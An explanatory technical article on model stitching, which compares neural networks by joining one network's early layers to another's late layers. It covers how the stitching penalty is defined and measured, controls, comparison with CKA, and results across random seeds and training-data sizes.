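# Stitching penalties between neural networks: how they vary with layer, random seed, width and training objective

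## What a stitching penalty is and how it is measured

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. An experimenter takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, joins them through a small trainable layer, and measures how well the hybrid performs a task, usually image classification. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers. When the penalty is near zero, the late layers work about as well with the other network's early layers as with their own.

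A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using stored weights and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. In a convolutional network, they form a grid laid over the image, with a fixed number of values (the channels) at each position. In a transformer, they form a list of fixed-length vectors called tokens, which for images correspond to small patches. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step on examples in random order. The random seed is the number that determines those random choices. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds end up with very different weights, often with almost the same test error.

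That leaves open whether they compute the same things on the way to the answer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of any other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations, and better networks have better versions of them. Under the second scenario, swapping layers between networks should cause little loss of performance, and layers from a better network should improve a worse one.

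### Building a stitched network

The method goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They placed the early layers of several networks in front of the late layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and called the results "Franken-CNNs". AlexNet alone got 43% of the validation images wrong. A hybrid joined directly, with nothing trained in between, got more than 99% wrong.

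This failure is unsurprising, because training does not fix the order of the channels. Channel 5 may respond to vertical edges in one network and channel 40 in the other. Bansal and colleagues point out that even two networks that differ only in channel order fail when joined directly. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) tested unaligned hybrids on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. It compared their outputs with the late network's own outputs using cross-entropy, a loss that grows with confident wrong answers. The hybrids averaged 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a 20-layer residual network (ResNet). A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30.

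Adding a trained linear map at the join reduced the error of Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids. When the early layers came from another ImageNet network, the error was 43% for a join at the first convolutional layer, 46% at the second, third and fourth, and 50% at the fifth. When they came from a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, the error rose from 43% at the first layer to 65% at the fifth.

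This section follows *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) in calling the network that supplies the early layers the source and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver.

1. Train the two networks and freeze them, so that none of their weights changes again.
2. Choose a cut, the layer position at which to join them. Keep the source's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
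3. Insert a stitch layer between the two parts. It turns activations with the source's number of channels into activations with the receiver's number.
4. Run training images through the hybrid and adjust the stitch layer, and only the stitch layer.
5. Measure the hybrid's error on test images that played no part in any of the training.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 at every cut gives a curve of error against depth, which is how most papers present the result.

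The usual stitch layer for convolutional networks is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every grid position to convert the source's channels into the receiver's. Bansal and colleagues put a batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, on each side of it. After training, the rescalings merge with the matrix into one affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector), so they make training easier without adding to what the stitch layer can express. For transformers, the stitch layer is one linear map that acts on each token separately. If the source's and receiver's grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity first resize the source's grid by interpolation.

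Using a 1×1 convolution as the stitch layer is a deliberately severe restriction. Between two layers with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, it has 4,096 weights, while an unrestricted linear map between the same activations would have about 4.3 billion. A powerful enough stitch layer could learn the task by itself, and the hybrid would then perform well regardless of how useful the source network's activations were. Bansal and colleagues also wanted the hybrid to have the same architecture as the original networks, which a 1×1 convolution allows because it can merge into a neighbouring layer. They tried kernels up to 9×9, and the test error hardly changed.

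### The definition and its sign

For a given source, receiver and cut,

> penalty = min over s of L(source up to the cut → s → receiver after the cut) − L(receiver)

Here s ranges over all stitch layers of the chosen kind, and L is a loss or an error rate, so lower is better. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, study the same difference, which they call "excess stitching risk". When L is the test error, the penalty is in percentage points. A penalty of 3 means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the source's causes three more mistakes per hundred images.

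A negative penalty means that the hybrid beats the receiver. The source's early layers, connected through the stitch layer, work better with the receiver's late layers than the receiver's own early layers did. Just below their formula, Bansal and colleagues write instead that a "non-negative" penalty means the source's representation is at least as good. Under the formula, that requires a non-positive penalty. The slip may come from the preceding lines, where they give test accuracy as an example of L. With accuracy, a positive difference would favor the source, but the formula takes the smallest L, which makes sense only if L is an error. Their figures plot differences in error.

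The paper also swaps the labels A and B between sections. In the abstract, network A supplies the bottom layers and B the top. In the section that defines the penalty, A supplies the top layers and B the bottom. Anyone who applies one section's labels to the other will get every directional result backwards, including the claim about better networks improving weaker ones.

Some papers report relative accuracy instead of the penalty. Relative accuracy is the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's, so 100% corresponds to a penalty of zero and values above 100% to a negative penalty. The penalty equals the shortfall from 100% multiplied by the receiver's accuracy. For example, if the receiver is right 95% of the time, a relative accuracy of 80% is a penalty of 19 percentage points.

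### An invented example, and the two ends of the curve

The table gives made-up results for stitching two imaginary networks in both directions. Both networks are for the same task, and the strong one has 5.0% test error while the weak one has 8.0%.

| Cut | Strong source, weak receiver: error | Penalty | Relative accuracy | Weak source, strong receiver: error | Penalty | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
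| Before the first layer | 8.0% | 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 0 | 100% |
| A quarter of the way | 8.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% | 5.4% | +0.4 | 99.6% |
| Halfway | 7.4% | −0.6 | 100.7% | 7.1% | +2.1 | 97.8% |
| Three quarters | 5.9% | −2.1 | 102.3% | 7.9% | +2.9 | 96.9% |
| After the last layer | 5.0% | −3.0 | 103.3% | 8.0% | +3.0 | 96.8% |

The top and bottom rows can be filled in without an experiment. Before the first layer, the hybrid is just the receiver, so the penalty is zero. After the last layer, the hybrid is just the source, so the penalty is the source's error minus the receiver's. The plots in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) have the same two fixed endpoints. They show how closely the hybrid's predictions agree with the receiver's, so the curve starts at 100% and ends at the source's own agreement with the receiver.

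The end value takes hold a little before the end. Insulla and colleagues prove this for squared error and a cut that leaves only the receiver's final linear layer. Write that layer as a matrix V, the stitch layer as a matrix S, and the source's own final layer as a matrix U. The hybrid multiplies the source's activations by VS. That is only one more linear readout of those activations, so it cannot do better than the best one, which is U if the source trained well. Nor need it do worse, since one can choose S so that VS equals U, provided the rows of V are independent. The smallest possible error of the hybrid is therefore the source's own error, whatever the receiver's earlier layers looked like. In a ResNet only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last block. Averaging is linear too, and the argument carries over to a cut after that block. (A source that never had a final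 layer for the task, because its training used no labels, has no error of its own to put here. The fixed value is then the error of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the source's last activations.)

At late cuts, the sign of the penalty mostly reflects which of the two networks is better, so the −2.1 at three quarters in the table is weak evidence of anything else. The −0.6 halfway is more interesting because half of the weak receiver's layers still have to process the strong source's activations, and no theorem guarantees that they can. The +2.1 in the other direction is also informative, since most of the damage has already occurred by the midpoint. One can also subtract the source's error, rather than the receiver's, from the hybrid's. Insulla and colleagues note that this compares the two sets of late layers while holding the source's early layers constant. At the halfway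 cut with the strong source, it gives 7.4 − 5.0 = +2.4, so the hybrid is considerably worse than the strong network, though still better than the weak one.

On 10,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the +0.2 in the second row could be due to chance.

### Training the stitch layer

There are two common procedures for finding the best s. In one, task loss matching, the experimenter runs images through the whole hybrid, compares its output with a target, and adjusts the stitch layer using the gradient passed back through the frozen receiver layers. The target can be the correct labels or the receiver's own outputs. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both in 2021 and found the results highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues have since reported that the two targets can lead to different behaviour, and they treat the two versions as separate methods.

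Direct matching fits the stitch layer without training it on the task. The experimenter records both networks' activations at the cut for the same images. Let X hold the source's activations and Y the receiver's, with one row per example (in a convolutional network, one row per grid position of each image). The stitch layer is the matrix M that makes XM as close as possible to Y in the least-squares sense. The solution is M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of X. This requires no labels or gradient steps, and a few images suffice; Balogh and Jelasity used 100. The experimenter uses the receiver's late layers only afterwards, to measure the hybrid's error.

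A good direct match puts a ceiling on the penalty. Suppose the best linear map leaves a mean squared error of ε between the mapped source activations and the receiver's, and suppose the receiver's late layers stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most κ. If R is the receiver's own risk, then for squared error Insulla and colleagues show that

> penalty ≤ κ²ε + 2κ√(εR)

The upper bound is low when ε is small and κ is modest. With many layers left after the cut, κ can be large, and then even a close match at the cut doesn't guarantee a close match at the output. A large ε doesn't necessarily mean the hybrid does badly, since the mismatch may lie in directions that have little effect on the late layers' output.

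Experimenters often start task loss matching from the direct matching solution. A third procedure, final feature matching, trains the stitch layer to reproduce the receiver's last-layer features and matters mainly for large pretrained models. Researchers dispute whether task loss matching measures similarity at all, because it can succeed by feeding the receiver activations unlike any it normally processes.

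The penalty is defined by the best possible stitch layer, and no layer found by training or matching can have a lower error than that one, so the measured penalty is an upper bound on the true one. The gap can be wide when training stops in a poor local optimum. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitch layers for the same pair of networks from 50 random starting points and 50 direct matching solutions. Most runs reached similar accuracy and some got stuck, but those that started from direct matching did consistently well. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, where they joined two large vision models after the second of 24 layers and trained the stitch layer on the task loss. The hybrid reached 25.1% accuracy from a random start and 51.7% when they used final feature matching as a preliminary stage.

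A low penalty is stronger evidence than a high one because it shows that a simple map can turn the source's activations into inputs that the receiver's late layers can use to do the task. A high penalty may mean that no such map exists or that the optimizer failed to find one.

### Two controls

The stitch layer itself might also cause a low penalty. To check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. This source has learned nothing, so a low error in this random-source control can come only from the stitch layer, the receiver's late layers and whatever image information survives the random weights. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, which suggests that the stitch layer alone doesn't produce low penalties there. But the penalty was low at the earliest cuts. A near-zero penalty after the first layer or two of a trained source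 is therefore poor evidence that the two networks learned the same features there, because random features do nearly as well.

Retraining all the receiver's late layers, rather than the stitch layer alone, makes the test less informative because the hybrid can then perform well with almost any source. With the same check, Bansal and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

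The self-stitch control tests whether a hybrid's lower error comes from the stitch layer rather than the source. A stitch layer adds trainable weights, and if the networks learned from one dataset while the test uses another, those weights can adapt the hybrid to the new task and lower its error without any help from the source. Mai and colleagues therefore insert an identical stitch layer into each of the two networks alone, at the same cut and with the same loss and data. Suppose a receiver has 8.0% error, the self-stitched receiver has 7.5%, and the hybrid has 7.6%. The penalty is −0.4 points, but the hybrid is 0.1 points worse than the self-stitched receiver, so the negative penalty is not evidence of a gain from the source. The control matters less when both networks are trained and tested on the same images and the stitch layer is linear, because there is little new to adapt to. Mai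 and colleagues used models pretrained on other data, and the stitch layer in their main experiments was a small two-layer network with more capacity than a linear map.

(Balogh and Jelasity use "self-stitching" more broadly, for joining any two layers of one network, including layers at different depths.)

### CKA, the usual alternative

Many papers set the stitching penalty beside centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares activations directly and trains nothing. Let X and Y again hold the two networks' activations for the same n inputs, one row per input, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

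> CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent way to compute it starts with a table, for each network, of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, once centered. It runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if one rotates either set of activations or multiplies all of them by a constant. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind.

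CKA is symmetric in X and Y, so it can show that two networks' layers differ but not which are better. A stitching penalty depends on the direction of stitching and can be negative. CKA also weighs all activations equally, whether or not the later layers use them. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 channels of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch layer can discard the noise. However, a stitching penalty applies only to the task on which it is measured.

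Csiszárik and colleagues showed how far CKA and stitching accuracy can diverge. They inserted a stitch layer into a single trained ResNet, initialized it to pass the activations through unchanged, and then trained it to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network's accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for ordinary stitches between different ResNets, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

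## Networks that differ only in their random seed, layer by layer

The simplest pair of networks to stitch has the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Their test errors are nearly equal, so the penalty is close to zero at both ends of the curve. Any rise in between comes from combining parts that were trained separately, and it would be large in the snowflakes scenario.

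Two groups ran this experiment independently in 2021. Both found a small penalty at most layers, with one clear exception near the input of a narrow network.

### The 2021 experiments

Bansal and colleagues trained two networks from different random initializations for each of six architectures. Three were ResNet-18s with 32, 64 and 128 channels in the first layer. The others were the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 768-dimensional tokens. The team cut the ResNets only between residual blocks, the groups of layers that add their input to their output.

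At every cut, the hybrid's test error on CIFAR-10 was close to that of the original networks. The paper plots the results as curves, and its summary table lists the error as "up to 3%". The ResNet-20s that Csiszárik and colleagues trained got about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. For a receiver like that, a 3-point penalty would mean over a third more mistakes, though the error would still be far below the 90% expected from random guessing. CKA between two seeds is less consistent, since in the same table it varies with the architecture and can be as low as 0.

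Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on disjoint sets of images and report a similar result. This rules out the explanation that networks trained on the same images are compatible only because both memorized the same examples.

Their transformer result is harder to interpret because both transformers trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, but the stitching used CIFAR-10 itself. The stitch layer, a 768×768 matrix, could therefore lower the error by adapting the hybrid from synthetic images to real ones, regardless of the source. A self-stitch control would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

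Csiszárik and colleagues used three convolutional architectures: Tiny-10 (a plain ten-layer network), ResNet-20 and Inception V1. They trained Inception V1 on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The two networks in a pair differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training images. The reported curves average 10 runs and compare direct matching with task loss matching.

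Task loss matching reached nearly perfect relative accuracy on ResNet-20, and its accuracy never collapsed on Tiny-10. Direct matching did clearly worse. Its accuracy stayed fairly high after each of the first five of ResNet-20's nine residual blocks and at almost every cut of Tiny-10, but it collapsed at several other cuts. The group also trained networks with and without batch normalization and with two different optimizers, and could stitch every pair they tested.

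The paper lists the results at each cut for one pair of Inception networks. CelebA's labels are unbalanced, so a model that always gives the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time. That is 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, so the raw relative accuracies make the stitched networks look better than they are. The last two columns of the table rescale the relative accuracies so that 0% is that model's accuracy and 100% is the receiver's.

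| Cut (Inception module) | Relative accuracy, direct matching | Relative accuracy, task loss matching | Rescaled, direct matching | Rescaled, task loss matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 99.45% | 99.88% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| 3b | 98.73% | 99.86% | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| 4a | 99.41% | 99.85% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| 4b | 99.21% | 99.84% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| 4c | 99.05% | 99.87% | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| 4d | 98.80% | 99.91% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
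| 4e | 98.88% | 100.01% | 90.9% | 100.1% |
| 5a | 99.98% | 100.07% | 99.8% | 100.6% |
| 5b | 99.92% | 100.08% | 99.4% | 100.6% |

With task loss matching, the hybrid never loses more than 1.3% of the receiver's lead over the constant guesser. With direct matching, it loses about a tenth of that lead at 3b, 4d and 4e, and almost nothing at the last two cuts, where the hybrid contains little of the receiver. Where values exceed 100%, the excess is less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

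The exception came right after ResNet-20's first convolution, where the hybrid kept only 80% of the receiver's accuracy, the worst result in the study. ResNet-20 averaged 91.95% accuracy, so the penalty was about 18 points, even though one might expect two networks to be most alike at this depth.

The number of channels is a likely cause. A 3×3 filter on a color image computes its output from 27 numbers, three color values for each of nine pixels. ResNet-20 has 16 filters in its first layer, so each network keeps at most 16 independent combinations of those 27 numbers. If two seeds keep different combinations, no 16×16 matrix can recover what the source network's filters dropped. A first layer with 64 filters, as in the standard ResNet-18, can keep all 27 dimensions, in which case a linear map can rebuild any filter the receiver uses. This argument is exact only before the first nonlinearity,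 where this cut lies. It also fits the group's finding that relative accuracy rises when both networks get wider.

### Finding the stitch layer

Despite the gap between the two procedures, Csiszárik and colleagues used direct matching to initialize task loss matching in their main experiments. They started every stitch layer from the least-squares solution and trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

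Training the stitch layer on the task loss is a non-convex problem because the gradient must pass back through the receiver's frozen nonlinear layers. A random initial matrix gives those layers activations unlike any they processed during training, so small changes to the matrix may hardly affect the output, and the optimizer can settle on a poor solution. Direct matching avoids this problem because its formula doesn't involve the frozen layers. Training that starts from the direct matching solution begins where those layers usually already work to some degree and the gradient is useful.

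Li and colleagues had run into this problem in 2016 when fitting linear maps between networks. Training got stuck in poor solutions at deeper layers, so they restricted their experiments to the shallowest ones. The 2021 comparison covered every cut of Tiny-10 in three pairs of networks, and least-squares starts proved more reliable than random ones.

Training from the least-squares solution can only move the mapped activations away from the receiver's own, since they start as close as possible. At the third layer of Tiny-10, Csiszárik and colleagues found that the fit to the receiver's activations got worse as the hybrid's loss fell. Least squares weights all activation errors equally, but some errors affect the later layers much more than others.

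Several stitch layers can work equally well. The group took pairs of trained stitch matrices for the same cut, each with a relative accuracy of at least 80%, and tested weighted averages of the two. At most cuts of Tiny-10, the averages did about as well as the originals, but at the first three they did worse. So at early cuts, good stitch layers can form separate clusters with worse solutions between them, and finding one that works doesn't establish a unique correspondence between the two networks' channels.

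Networks trained from two seeds also seem to spread similar information over their channels in different mixtures, not just in a different order. A matrix that only reorders 64 channels has zeros in 98% of its entries. When Csiszárik and colleagues pushed the entries of the stitch matrix towards zero, the accuracy of direct matching fell drastically at around 80 to 90% zeros, while task loss matching still found a usable alignment. With 90% zeros, each of 64 receiver channels is on average a blend of about six source channels.

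### Joining the halves directly

Hybrids of two seeds fail without a stitch layer. Csiszárik and colleagues' CIFAR-10 hybrids did worse on average than a model that gives every class equal probability, because they put high probability on classes to which the receiver gave low probability. Their cross-entropies varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.96 for Tiny-10 and 2.91 for ResNet-20. For Inception V1 on CelebA, the average cross-entropy was 0.36 ± 0.08, which is on a different scale because CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels.

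The failure also occurs outside classification. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), describes an experiment with autoencoders that he and his colleagues first published in 2023. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that list. The team trained autoencoders with five seeds on each of four image datasets and paired the encoder from one seed with the decoder from another. The average mean squared error of the reconstructions rose from 0.0016 to 0.10, a factor of more than 60. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.0019 to 0.087.

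They repeated the test with variational autoencoders, whose training keeps the codes within a regular distribution. The error was again high, but the decoder turned the other network's codes into what looked like meaningful images that differed from the originals.

Maiorca and his colleagues removed most of the error without a stitch layer by training new autoencoders that replaced each code with a list of its similarities to the codes of a fixed set of reference images. These similarities stay the same if one network's axes are rotated relative to the other's. The average error of the cross-seed pairs fell to 0.008, compared with 0.003 for an encoder and decoder from the same run. The remaining difference was uneven, and on CIFAR-100 the cross-seed error averaged 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.012.

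Direct joining can work when two networks share part of their training history. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) tested it on "spawned" pairs, which start as one network and split into two copies partway through training. In these pairs, a layer of one network gives nearly the same output whether its input comes from its own network's earlier layers or from the other's, and the paper connects the experiment to this property.

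*Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of a base language model, trained only to predict text, to the upper layers of a version of the same model after further training, and vice versa. Every hybrid produced fluent text without a stitch layer. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, stayed at 6.0 to 6.7 for the Apertus model and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. The two networks in each pair differ more in what they learned than networks trained from different seeds do, since one had extra training of a different kind. But their channels still correspond because they started from the same weights.

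Networks without that shared history can't always use each other's activations, even when they are equally good at the task. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, found this by training small two-block transformers independently on a retrieval task and passing intermediate activations from one to another, without fitting a map to the particular pair. Direct exchange worked substantially better when training included an extra loss that tied the activations to a shared, fixed set of meanings.

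### Early cuts, late cuts and untrained sources

Lenc and Vedaldi drew the first conclusions about depth in 2014. Their source network trained on ImageNet differed slightly in structure from AlexNet, so this was not purely a comparison of seeds. Hybrids using this source lost little performance up to the fourth convolutional layer and more at the fifth, where a source trained on Places did far worse. A source trained on both datasets did slightly worse than the ImageNet source up to the fourth layer. Lenc and Vedaldi interpreted the first two layers as generic image codes and the fifth as more specific to the task.

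The 2021 seed experiments show no comparable loss at late cuts, so training two networks separately doesn't inevitably raise the penalty there. The low penalties at early cuts recurred, except in ResNet-20, but they have a less interesting explanation.

An untrained source also does well at early cuts. Bansal and colleagues ran a control with a random source network on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the penalty became high only at later cuts. CKA followed the same pattern, with the early layers of the trained and random networks scoring as similar, so the low penalties were not peculiar to stitching.

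The dimension count from ResNet-20 helps explain why random layers do so well near the input. Sixty-four random 3×3 filters almost certainly span all 27 dimensions of their input patch, so before any nonlinearity, a linear stitch layer could combine them into exactly the filters that the receiver learned. The cuts come after a nonlinearity, which makes the recovery only approximate. But most of the information in the image is still available, and almost all of the receiver's trained layers remain to process it.

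In deeper layers, each position depends on a larger patch of the input. After five 3×3 convolutions without downsampling, the patch is 11 pixels wide and contains 363 numbers, far more than 64 channels can hold. A trained source keeps information that helps with the task, while random filters keep an arbitrary selection of it. The nonlinearities also make it harder for a linear map to undo the mixing. At the last cut, the hybrid is a linear classifier on random features.

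Since a low penalty at an early cut is weak evidence by itself, the more informative quantity is the gap between trained and untrained sources at the same cut with the same receiver:

> gap = error(untrained source → receiver) − error(trained source → receiver)

Subtracting penalties gives the same result as subtracting errors, because the receiver's own error cancels. A 1-point penalty is very informative at a cut where an untrained source gives a 30-point penalty, but barely informative where an untrained source gives 1.5 points.

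The gap also needs careful interpretation at late cuts. When only a linear layer of the receiver remains, the hybrid has the same error as the source, so the gap is large for any accurate source. Middle cuts are best for comparing two seeds, because random features no longer suffice there and much of the receiver still has to process the source's activations.

### The stitching-connectivity conjecture

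Based on their seed results, Bansal and colleagues conjectured that two networks with the same architecture can be stitched at every layer with a low penalty if both are trained by stochastic gradient descent, with independent seeds and independent samples from the same data distribution. The conjecture applies to natural architectures and data distributions. They call pairs of networks that can be stitched this way "stitching-connected".

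Replacing more and more of one network's layers with the other's then gives a chain of working networks from the first to the second, all with the same architecture. This resembles mode connectivity, an earlier finding that a continuous path of low-loss weights often joins two trained networks. Stitching instead gives a few separate steps, and each intermediate network consists of recognizable parts of the two originals.

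The conjecture is not trivial, because an enormous number of weight settings let a large network fit its training data, and different settings could produce the same outputs in incompatible ways. If the conjecture holds, gradient descent tends to find settings that give networks interchangeable parts.

The conjecture is informal and doesn't precisely define "natural" or "low". The supporting experiments used one pair of networks per architecture, on small images in ten classes. The 18-point penalty after ResNet-20's first convolution is hard to call low. Better training of the stitch layer might reduce it, since a measured penalty is only an upper bound, or the conjecture might need a condition on width. The dimension count favors the second explanation, because training cannot restore information that the source's filters have dropped.

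Researchers in 2026 mostly confirmed that networks trained from different seeds are compatible, but questioned what that compatibility means. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) stitched pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their seed, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using only orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. Fitting such a map normally requires knowing which activations in the two networks come from the same image. In many cases the paper's method found a map without that information, using only the arrangement of 1,024 activations, and reached similar accuracy. The two networks must therefore arrange images in much the same way overall. Csiszárik and colleagues similarly observed that orthogonal maps did as well as unrestricted linear ones at later layers.

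Athanasiadis and colleagues tested two seeds of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three random initializations. They measured how closely the hybrid's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's for each image, which is stricter than comparing accuracy because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. Under ordinary stitching, agreement was high in the deep layers.

They then trained the stitch layer on artificial images. Starting from noise, they adjusted each image until the source's activations at the cut nearly matched its activations for a real photograph. The stitch layer had to make the hybrid reproduce the receiver's response to the artificial image. If the receiver also responds to the artificial image as it does to the photograph, the stitch layer works on real test images. Otherwise, it learns the wrong mapping from the source's activations to the receiver's.

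On this test, agreement dropped more sharply when two seeds were stitched together than when a network was stitched to itself. Networks from two seeds can therefore use each other's activations even when they are insensitive to different changes in the image. Agreement between seeds was consistently higher for networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. Bansal and colleagues claim that different seeds have essentially equivalent internal representations. Given these results, a low penalty supports that claim for ordinary images and the task at hand, but not for every input.

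The evidence for transformers has broadened since 2021. Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated their experiments on ViT-Tiny and, using images from 100 ImageNet classes, on the larger ViT-Base. They report that their main conclusions held. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether stitching can identify corresponding layers, using ten vision transformers and ten ResNets.

For language models the evidence is less direct. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. He trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features and rebuild the activations from them. An autoencoder trained on one seed rebuilt another seed's raw activations worse than a constant average. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, its score came within 0.025 of its score on its own network, on a scale where 1 is perfect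 reconstruction and 0 is the constant average. This happened at every internal position he tested. The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

We would expect this if networks trained from different seeds learned similar features and differed mainly in their choice of axes. But the score measures reconstruction, not how well one model's late layers predict text from the other's activations. McCann, an independent researcher, says that models with more than ten billion parameters still need to be tested.

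## Layers trained on more data or for longer, placed in weaker networks

The Anna Karenina scenario predicts that a better network's early layers will improve a weaker network when stitched into it. Bansal and colleagues call this "more is better" and tested it in 2021 by varying the amount of training data, the training time and the width. In the data and training-time experiments, every network was a ResNet-18 with 64 channels in its first layer, trained on CIFAR-10.

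### Sources trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images

The receiver in the data experiment trained on 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set. The team stitched it to sources trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images. According to the paper's appendix, all the ResNets trained for 64,000 gradient steps. If the batch sizes were also equal, the sources had the same amount of training but on different numbers of distinct images, so the 5,000-image network trained on each of its images five times as often as the 25,000-image network.

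The paper plots the penalties as curves and describes them in the text, but gives no table of values. All the sources do about equally well at the first few cuts, but at the middle cuts the hybrid gets worse quickly as the source's training set shrinks. With the 25,000-image source, the hybrid does better than the receiver alone, so the penalty is negative.

The 10,000-image source serves as a baseline because it had as much data as the receiver. The baseline also helps because Bansal and colleagues say only that they trained the stitch layer on "the train set of the task", which could mean all 50,000 images or just the receiver's 10,000. If they used all 50,000, the hybrid learned from 40,000 images that the receiver never saw. The stitch layer has 262,144 weights at the last cuts of a ResNet-18, so it could make some use of the extra images. The 10,000-image source would get much the same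 benefit, so comparing the 25,000-image curve with the 10,000-image curve, instead of with zero, should remove most of it.

The appendix also describes the receiver inconsistently. When discussing CKA, it cites the same plot as evidence that layers trained on more data are compatible with the 5,000-image model, but elsewhere it cites the plot for a receiver trained on the full dataset. The full-dataset description is hard to reconcile with the reported improvement, because a receiver trained on all 50,000 images should be better than any of the sources. The main text says the receiver was trained on 10,000 images, which fits the results.

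### Which improvements count as evidence

Part of the negative penalty does not depend on the two networks being similar internally. At the end of the curve, the penalty is the 25,000-image network's error minus the 10,000-image network's error, which is negative because more data made the first network better. By Insulla and colleagues' argument, the penalty at the cut after the last residual block would also be negative without any internal similarity.

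A cut with one or two residual blocks left in the receiver is not a much better test. Each block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so some of the stitched activations reach the final layer without passing through those convolutions. Some of the source's advantage could therefore reach the final layer even if the receiver's convolutions did nothing useful with it.

Results at the first few cuts can't support the claim either, because more data makes no visible difference there and even untrained sources do well at the earliest cuts.

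That leaves the middle cuts, which are also the most informative for comparing seeds. The paper finds that the amount of data matters most there. It doesn't state the first cut at which the 25,000-image source beats the receiver. But in the same paper, networks trained from two seeds on equal amounts of data can be stitched with a penalty of at most 3 points. A source that does clearly better than the 10,000-image baseline at a middle cut should therefore have a penalty near or below zero.

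A linear probe would make the test sharper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the receiver has 20% error, the better source has 12%, and the hybrid joined halfway has 17%. If a linear classifier trained directly on the source's halfway activations has 35% error, the receiver's late layers are doing most of the remaining computation, and they do it better than with their own early layers. If the probe already has 17% error, the improvement is weak evidence about the receiver, because a single linear layer could have done as well. Bansal and colleagues reject linear probes as a measure of early layers because the classes are not yet linearly separable there. A probe would be useful as a control for the same reason, but they don't report one for this experiment.

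Late layers can do better with activations they never encountered in training. One explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that the receiver's mistakes on new images often begin in its early layers. After training, the late layers usually classify the receiver's own training images correctly. The receiver misclassifies a new image of a cat when its early layers turn the image into activations unlike those of the cats it was trained on. Early layers trained on more images can turn the same photograph into more typical cat activations, which the unchanged late layers then classify correctly.

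### Why the layers might not have been compatible

A better network may lack features that a weaker network uses. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a network trained on few images that relies on simple features, such as sky or horizontal lines. A network trained on many images might rely only on complex ones, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weaker network's late layers would need information about whether the picture contains sky, and no linear map could recover that information if the better network had dropped it. The hybrid would then do worse than the receiver at the middle cuts, even though its source was the better network.

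The negative penalties suggest that this didn't happen on CIFAR-10. The 25,000-image network kept enough of the information that the 10,000-image network's late layers use, in a form that one matrix per grid position could convert.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) reported something closer to the imagined failure in language models, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They used 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2020. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences. On misleading pairs with many words in common, the best copies used syntax and got up to 50% right, while the worst relied on the shared words and got almost none right.

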